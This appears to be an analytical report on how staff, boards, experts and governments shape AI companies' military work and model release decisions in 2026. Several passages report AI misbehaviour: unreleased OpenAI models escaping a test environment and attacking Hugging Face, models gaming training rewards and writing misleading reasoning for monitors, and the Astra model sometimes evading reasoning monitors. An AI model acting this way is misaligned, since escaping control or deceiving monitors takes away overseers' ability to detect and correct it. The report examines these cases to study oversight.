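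The most sought-after researchers were still scarce in 2026, and Pichai held several meetings to try to keep Dean and his colleagues. But most employees were in a weaker position than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI had reduced their influence. Belfield had warned that the growing number of people training in the field could weaken everyone's bargaining power.

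There is no public evidence that any of the scarcest experts threatened to leave over the contract, so the failure in 2026 doesn't refute the idea that scarce experts can bargain. It does suggest that being hard to replace achieves little unless experts use it as leverage. Even a threat from Dean might have failed if Google thought that refusing the Pentagon would hurt the company more than losing him.

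The shared culture also remained. Hundreds of people at competing companies agreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they agreed less about what to ask for. The February letter called for limits on two uses. On surveillance, the petition to Dean called only for protection for Americans, which Turner later regretted. The April letter called for Google to refuse all classified work, and Turner signed it even though he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line.

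Belfield also suggested treating employees, managers and the government as three players who must all agree before AI companies work widely on autonomous weapons. The 2026 contract counts against applying this to military AI in general, because managers and the government went ahead over the objections of a large group of staff. Employees had no formal veto, and in 2018 they had only made it more attractive for managers to say no.

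### Other explanations

Google's managers had prepared for another protest. Laura Nolan says that after Maven they closed many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the 2026 negotiations. This probably helps explain why fewer people signed, though not why managers wanted military work enough to resist their staff.

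The money at stake partly explains how much influence staff campaigns have had. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. But Google gave up its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, so a large sum didn't always outweigh the staff's objections, although Google may also have doubted that it would win.

Google could also point to competitors that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, which made refusing look futile and expensive. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because other companies were also willing to do the work in 2018 and Google still withdrew.

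The government's treatment of Anthropic was new, as it had done nothing comparable to Google after Google dropped Maven. By April 2026, Google's managers had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors for refusing the same language, and Google also had government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. The threat of similar treatment can't explain why Google started back toward military work in 2022, or why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which faced the same government. It might partly explain the change to the principles in February 2025, since President Trump had returned to office two weeks earlier.

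The most plausible account combines these explanations. A growing market led Google's managers to seek defence work years before the 2026 dispute, and those managers made protests harder to organise. The punishment of Anthropic then made refusing seem dangerous. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered, because there are only two decisions to compare and they differ in so many ways.

The kind of contract probably mattered too. Maven had an obvious military purpose, and so did the drone contest that Google left in February 2026 after its ethics review. A contract for any lawful use doesn't name a project that staff or reviewers could object to. Google's employees may never learn what the Pentagon does with Gemini on classified networks, so they will find it hard to organise against a specific use.

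## Safety staff, boards and release decisions at AI companies

Safety staff at AI companies usually have an official part in decisions to release new models, unlike the Google employees who opposed the Pentagon contract, who had none in that decision. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework describing how they assess a model's dangers before release.

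### Who decides

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the development of better AI. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

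The group has more control over how OpenAI classifies a model than over its release. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A model rated High must have safeguards in place before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. So although the group can't block a release, it might delay one by finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's release decisions. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's thresholds allowed it. The committee is not publicly known to have done so.

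OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has stricter wording. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company could be fined under California's SB 53 for breaking this promise, but it judges for itself what is acceptable.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Since both must approve the report, the officer appears to have a veto, though an employee may find it hard to use against the chief executive.

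Anthropic normally tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about release decisions after making them. The trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic needs both bodies to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. That argument resembles taking a job because somebody else would do it anyway, so it is sensible to require more approval for it.

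At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google. A separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that a model with a critical capability needs a safety case, a documented argument that severe risks are acceptably low, and that a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. The latest version of the company's safety framework added a section on governance, but the analysis in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

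### Rules loosened and tightened

The companies can rewrite these frameworks, and have done so often.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to design tests for the next level of danger before reaching the current one | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to reduce safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser |
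| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must withstand | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Began regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Raised its security standard against misuse | Tighter |
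| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools | Tighter |

Anthropic mostly loosened its promises about what it would do and tightened those about what it would disclose. Some of the changes look conveniently timed. For example, the May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the dangers at that level didn't depend much on employees stealing a model.

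The most important change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

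Anthropic still promises to delay only for models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even then, the promise applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the danger. If even one careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic makes no promise, though it says it might pause anyway. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

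Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but the change gives its safety staff less influence. Under the old rule, an employee who thought safeguards were inadequate could demand a pause by pointing to a published promise. Under the new one, the employee may also have to show that pausing would do more good than harm given what competitors are doing, and executives probably know more about competitors. But the old promise would have helped staff little if Anthropic had dropped it the first time it became expensive.

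OpenAI's exception for competitors has stricter conditions. The company must confirm that a competitor has released such a system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

### The board that fired its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI and had a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, so the directors had the right to fire him, but he returned within five days.

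Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to fire Altman. The threat met all the conditions in Gehlbach's model of exit. The employees would have lost little by moving to Microsoft, and the board couldn't replace nearly the whole staff. The employees also had money at stake in keeping Altman, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

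The directors published almost no evidence for their accusation, which left employees to choose between a vague charge and a leader they knew. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal and concerns about product safety hadn't prompted it. The finding about product safety doesn't necessarily contradict Toner's account, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety, even if they have no objection to a particular product.

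The crisis shows that a board's formal authority can fail when staff and investors both resist it, but firing a popular chief executive is an extreme use of that authority. Employees would be much less likely to threaten to quit if a board postponed a model by a month. Still, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats while Altman kept his job, and later directors probably remember that.

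### Safety staff who left

People who left OpenAI have sometimes had large effects outside the company. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of its researchers left and founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. The new company had different policies, but it was also another competitor in the race to develop AI. People who left later mostly had less effect.

| Who left or changed jobs | What they asked for | What happened afterwards |
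| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company | OpenAI stopped enforcing its non-disparagement agreements |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | More effort on safety, security and preparing for future models | OpenAI dissolved his team, then created a safety committee |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Freedom to publish, and independence from the industry | OpenAI dissolved his team |
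| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | Honesty from AI companies about the regulation they need | No clear change |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI, 2025 | Nothing in public; he moved to health care work at the company | OpenAI put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific; he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions | No clear change |

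Leike's resignation is the event most likely to have influenced how OpenAI makes release decisions. He and Sutskever led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but *Fortune* reported that the team never got close to that amount. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

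Later that month OpenAI set up a safety committee led by Altman (Roth, *OpenAI has a new safety team*). In September OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay releases, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter (Peters). The departures probably contributed to this, since they had embarrassed the company, but OpenAI was also facing questions from senators and anger over its non-disparagement agreements.

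Leike had wanted more resources for safety work, and a committee requires far fewer. This case fits Redwood Research's warning that companies spend as little as they can to satisfy pressure.

Reorganisations can also weaken safety staff without anyone resigning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* covers Candela's move from head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for each type of risk all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that specialists in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The main concern is that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more,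 although Jain may.

### Releases that companies delayed, restricted or rushed

| Release | What the company did | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | Released it in stages over nine months | Researchers and executives agreed, and there was little money at stake |
| Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | Held back a finished chatbot for months | Executives feared starting a race |
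| GPT-4o, OpenAI, May 2024 | Reportedly gave safety testers about a week | A launch date |
| o3, OpenAI, April 2025 | Reportedly gave some testers only days | Competition |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Released it despite testers' doubts, then withdrew it | Good user ratings, then public complaints |
| First open-weight model since GPT-2, OpenAI, July 2025 | Postponed it for more safety tests | Executives knew they couldn't take it back |
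| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April 2026 | Gave access only to selected organisations | Executives responding to test results |
| Astra, OpenAI, August 2026 | Paused some work, then limited its cyber features | An accident, test results and the framework |

The reports of shortened testing come from unnamed insiders. The *Washington Post* described employees who felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in time for a launch the company had already planned. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said it hadn't cut corners. The *Financial Times* reported the short tests of o3 and compared them with the roughly six months spent testing GPT-4. Faster automated tests could explain part of the difference, though competition is the more obvious reason.

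By its own account, OpenAI overruled some of its expert testers in April 2025. They thought an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because formal tests and ratings from users who had tried it looked good. The update turned out to flatter people and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern they couldn't quantify. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even on imperfect evidence.

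Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 had little effect on competition among AI companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. By Dahl's measure, Anthropic's executives strongly influenced when Claude was released but had very little influence on when the public got a capable chatbot.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos less well. In April 2026 the company limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Six weeks earlier it had dropped its promise to pause, and cyberattacks aren't among the capability thresholds in its current policy, so the policy probably didn't require the restriction. Safety staff and other researchers supplied the test results, but there is no public sign that they had to overcome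 resistance from executives. The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, although it also brought publicity and goodwill from large customers.

Anthropic released a safer version in June, and one of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Since November 2026, Anthropic has offered one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is generally available, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Executives can accept this arrangement much more easily than a ban because the company earns money from the model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities.

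### Astra

The public record is most detailed for OpenAI's Astra. In the summer of 2026, other unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

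On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. By 18 August, it had also gone two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

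OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model to the public two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber features, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much this pushed back the release.

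Several things pushed OpenAI toward caution. Its staff found the dangerous abilities, and the framework linked them to specific requirements. The law may have added pressure, because the document OpenAI wrote for California defines its top tier of cyber risk the same way as the Critical threshold. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. But the accident probably mattered most. Astra had played no part in the breach, but the accident led OpenAI to stop a wide range of research, including work on other models.

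OpenAI's framework hadn't prepared it well for this situation. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it announced a revision eleven days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, then rated and released the model using the existing thresholds.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. The case for releasing it was that Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach and run without the usual safeguards, OpenAI's previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. It is not public whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group advised waiting.

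The new monitoring rules may matter more than the delay. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that a launch was dangerous to stop it. With these rules, OpenAI has given its staff more power to interrupt training than to stop a release.

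The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If those models used a quarter of a company's computing power, monitoring would use 5% of the total, more than the 3% that commenters thought too generous for Shlegeris's ten insiders. OpenAI has since let outside organisations review its safeguards and monitoring.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to people who spoke to Mills in November 2026. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They get better at gaming the rewards they receive in training, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.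 Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and others feared executives would put profits first.

One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed starting to train a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

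Anthropic is right about internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the evaluation group METR, had made the same point in January 2025. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue goals of its own while the company trains it or uses it for research. The Hugging Face breach has since provided an example.

Employees who ask only that a company not release a model could therefore get what they ask for and still achieve little. The company would lose some sales but could keep using the model to build a more powerful one. The model would also never reach the stage where safety staff have their clearest role. OpenAI's 2025 framework does cover internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks,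 but publishing it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If executives followed this rule, safety staff could raise objections before the company had a finished model to sell.

### A shared limit

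Pachocki went further that month. He wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. Pachocki runs OpenAI's research, and few technical experts are better placed to influence a company. Altman called the essay important.

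On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI had lost ground this way over the summer, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want common rules.

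Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. If the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually appeared were p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models until their developers had shown that their safeguards worked.

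Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model better at hacking or research while the model's perplexity stayed about the same. Models also learn to game their rewards during reinforcement learning, so the limit could encourage the kind of training that worries the companies' own staff. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would help if those tests measured what a model can do after all its training. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would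 be and how a company would pass the check, so it doesn't yet require anyone to delay a model.

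## Expert opinion and government decisions on AI

A government could require every AI company in its territory to follow the kind of limit that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing. Well-known researchers have asked governments to restrain AI since at least 2023, and in June 2026 the US government held back two companies' new models. But its officials were worried about hacking, and they probably acted much more because of what the models could already do than because some researchers expect AI to kill everyone.

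### What the experts believe

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by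 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

About 58% of the experts surveyed expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this survey and the first one in 2025. The institute's summary doesn't give a response rate or cover extinction.

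The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put the same measure at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The best-known survey on extinction risk from AI dates from 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

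Small changes in wording affected respondents' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Some respondents were asked only about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%, although this is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Who was asked mattered even more. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a similar question, the median answer was around 50%.

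Some prominent specialists are far more worried than the typical respondent was in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. The median expert on the institute's panel expects even a less demanding milestone to come more than two decades later.

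### Picking an expert

Expert opinions vary so widely that officials can find a distinguished expert to support almost any policy. A minister could fill a respectable-looking committee with respondents to the AI Impacts survey who put the risk below 10%, or with those who put it higher.

American policy on AI has changed much more abruptly than expert opinion. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although researchers had not suddenly become less worried. The main difference was the president, as it probably was when Nixon gave up the biological weapons that Johnson had kept.

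But Trump's own policy also changed. After opposing AI regulation for more than a year, he signed an order in June 2026 on testing advanced models. By then, AI models had become much better at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from Biden's concern with safety, such as whether AI shares human values, to a concern with security. Experts who measured the models' hacking ability may therefore have had more influence on Trump than those who predicted a catastrophe.

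### Public warnings

| Warning | What it asked for | What governments did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Imposed no pause |
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | No single policy; he wanted to speak freely about the dangers | Britain planned a summit |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Making the risk a global priority | Britain held the summit and founded a testing institute |
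| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Imposed no ban |
| Hinton and Christiano, November 2026 | More caution, and from Christiano a halt to work on better training algorithms | Trump and Xi discussed guardrails |

Britain in 2023 offers the best case that experts influenced government decisions on AI. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce, largely to give the country its own capability in large AI models. In May, Hinton, who had helped invent modern neural networks, left Google. At the end of the month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The Problem* (2024), by MIRI, a research institute that expects AI to cause a catastrophe, describes the statement as widely endorsed by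 senior researchers.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind six days before the statement came out, and announced an international summit about a week after it. The taskforce turned to studying extreme risks and became the AI Safety Institute in November. The warnings plausibly explain this change, since the taskforce was originally meant mostly to help Britain keep up with other countries. But ChatGPT had also made governments pay attention to AI, and Sunak wanted a leading role for Britain. The warnings did not lead Britain to restrict any model.

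The November 2026 warnings are too recent to judge properly. On 9 November Christiano began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that he meant AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

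Christiano may have more influence through his job than through his lectures. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the improvements. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic shared it.

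### Scientific panels and government testers

Governments at the British summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, leads about 100 experts who summarise the evidence on advanced AI but, by design, make no policy recommendations. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is also meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. Neither group can block an AI release, and there is no known case of either changing one. They could still affect later laws by giving officials a common account of the evidence, as the ozone assessments did.

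Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Its access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US officials had made sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)).

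The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Testers at both bodies have improved products. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This work is useful, but fixing a flaw is much cheaper for a company than delaying a model.

Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a secret test of their hacking ability. The order didn't give CAISI a veto, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

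The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off signing that draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The final number looks more like a political compromise than an expert estimate of how long testing takes.

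Outside experts can't easily check the government's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent body would catch an error. It suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on AI companies for money.

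### Two releases that the government held back

Although the order is voluntary, in June 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, saying that researchers had reproduced the same behaviour on older and competing models. Techopedia reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. CAISI had confirmed that the classifier stopped the worrying technique in more than 99% of attempts.

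The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first, with officials approving each customer's access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. OpenAI complied, and about 20 partners got the model on 26 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

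Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration allowed a general release after more testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). He had an obvious reason to speak well of officials who could delay his next model, but the restricted preview certainly took place.

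The government clearly delayed most people's access to GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. The influence of CAISI's experts is less clear. In both cases, their tests preceded a decision to allow the model's release, so they may have had more influence on ending the restrictions than on imposing them. The requests to OpenAI grew out of conversations with the White House's cyber and science offices, whose staff presumably include people who understand the technology. But a politician who has read about AI hacking could want a delay without much expert advice.

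A case where officials followed CAISI's advice against a release would be better evidence, but one might never become public. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

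### Access to leaders in Washington and Beijing

In Washington, the technical experts who get to meet the president about AI often run AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who was a researcher before he led Anthropic, called for common safety standards and for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier AI company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, claimed that essays like his were "shaping US policy right now".

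Later that month Amodei and other company leaders met Trump, who announced that they had signed a "morally binding" safety agreement. It asks companies to work with external auditors, but it has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). So if Amodei's essay influenced the agreement, he got a much weaker version of what he had asked for. Several companies' models had also escaped from test environments that summer, which gave Trump a reason to act even without Amodei's essay.

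Chinese leaders hear from scientists more formally, through study sessions that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, holds with outside lecturers. In April 2025 the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has signed warnings about AI alongside Bengio and Hinton, received a personal letter from President Xi Jinping in 2024. The lecture and the letter are not evidence that either scientist changed policy, and the discussions that might provide such evidence are secret.

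The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea of losing control of AI in official Chinese documents to a safety framework from September 2024, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later, a new version added a principle of preventing loss of control. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". This sequence resembles Haas's account of an epistemic community, in which experts' ideas spread through official bodies before leaders adopt them. But the same sequence would also appear if Chinese officials had simply read the same warnings as everyone else.

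On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with people's and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view. The Chinese company Zhipu still wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss extinction openly, but it gives little reason to expect them to slow AI development.

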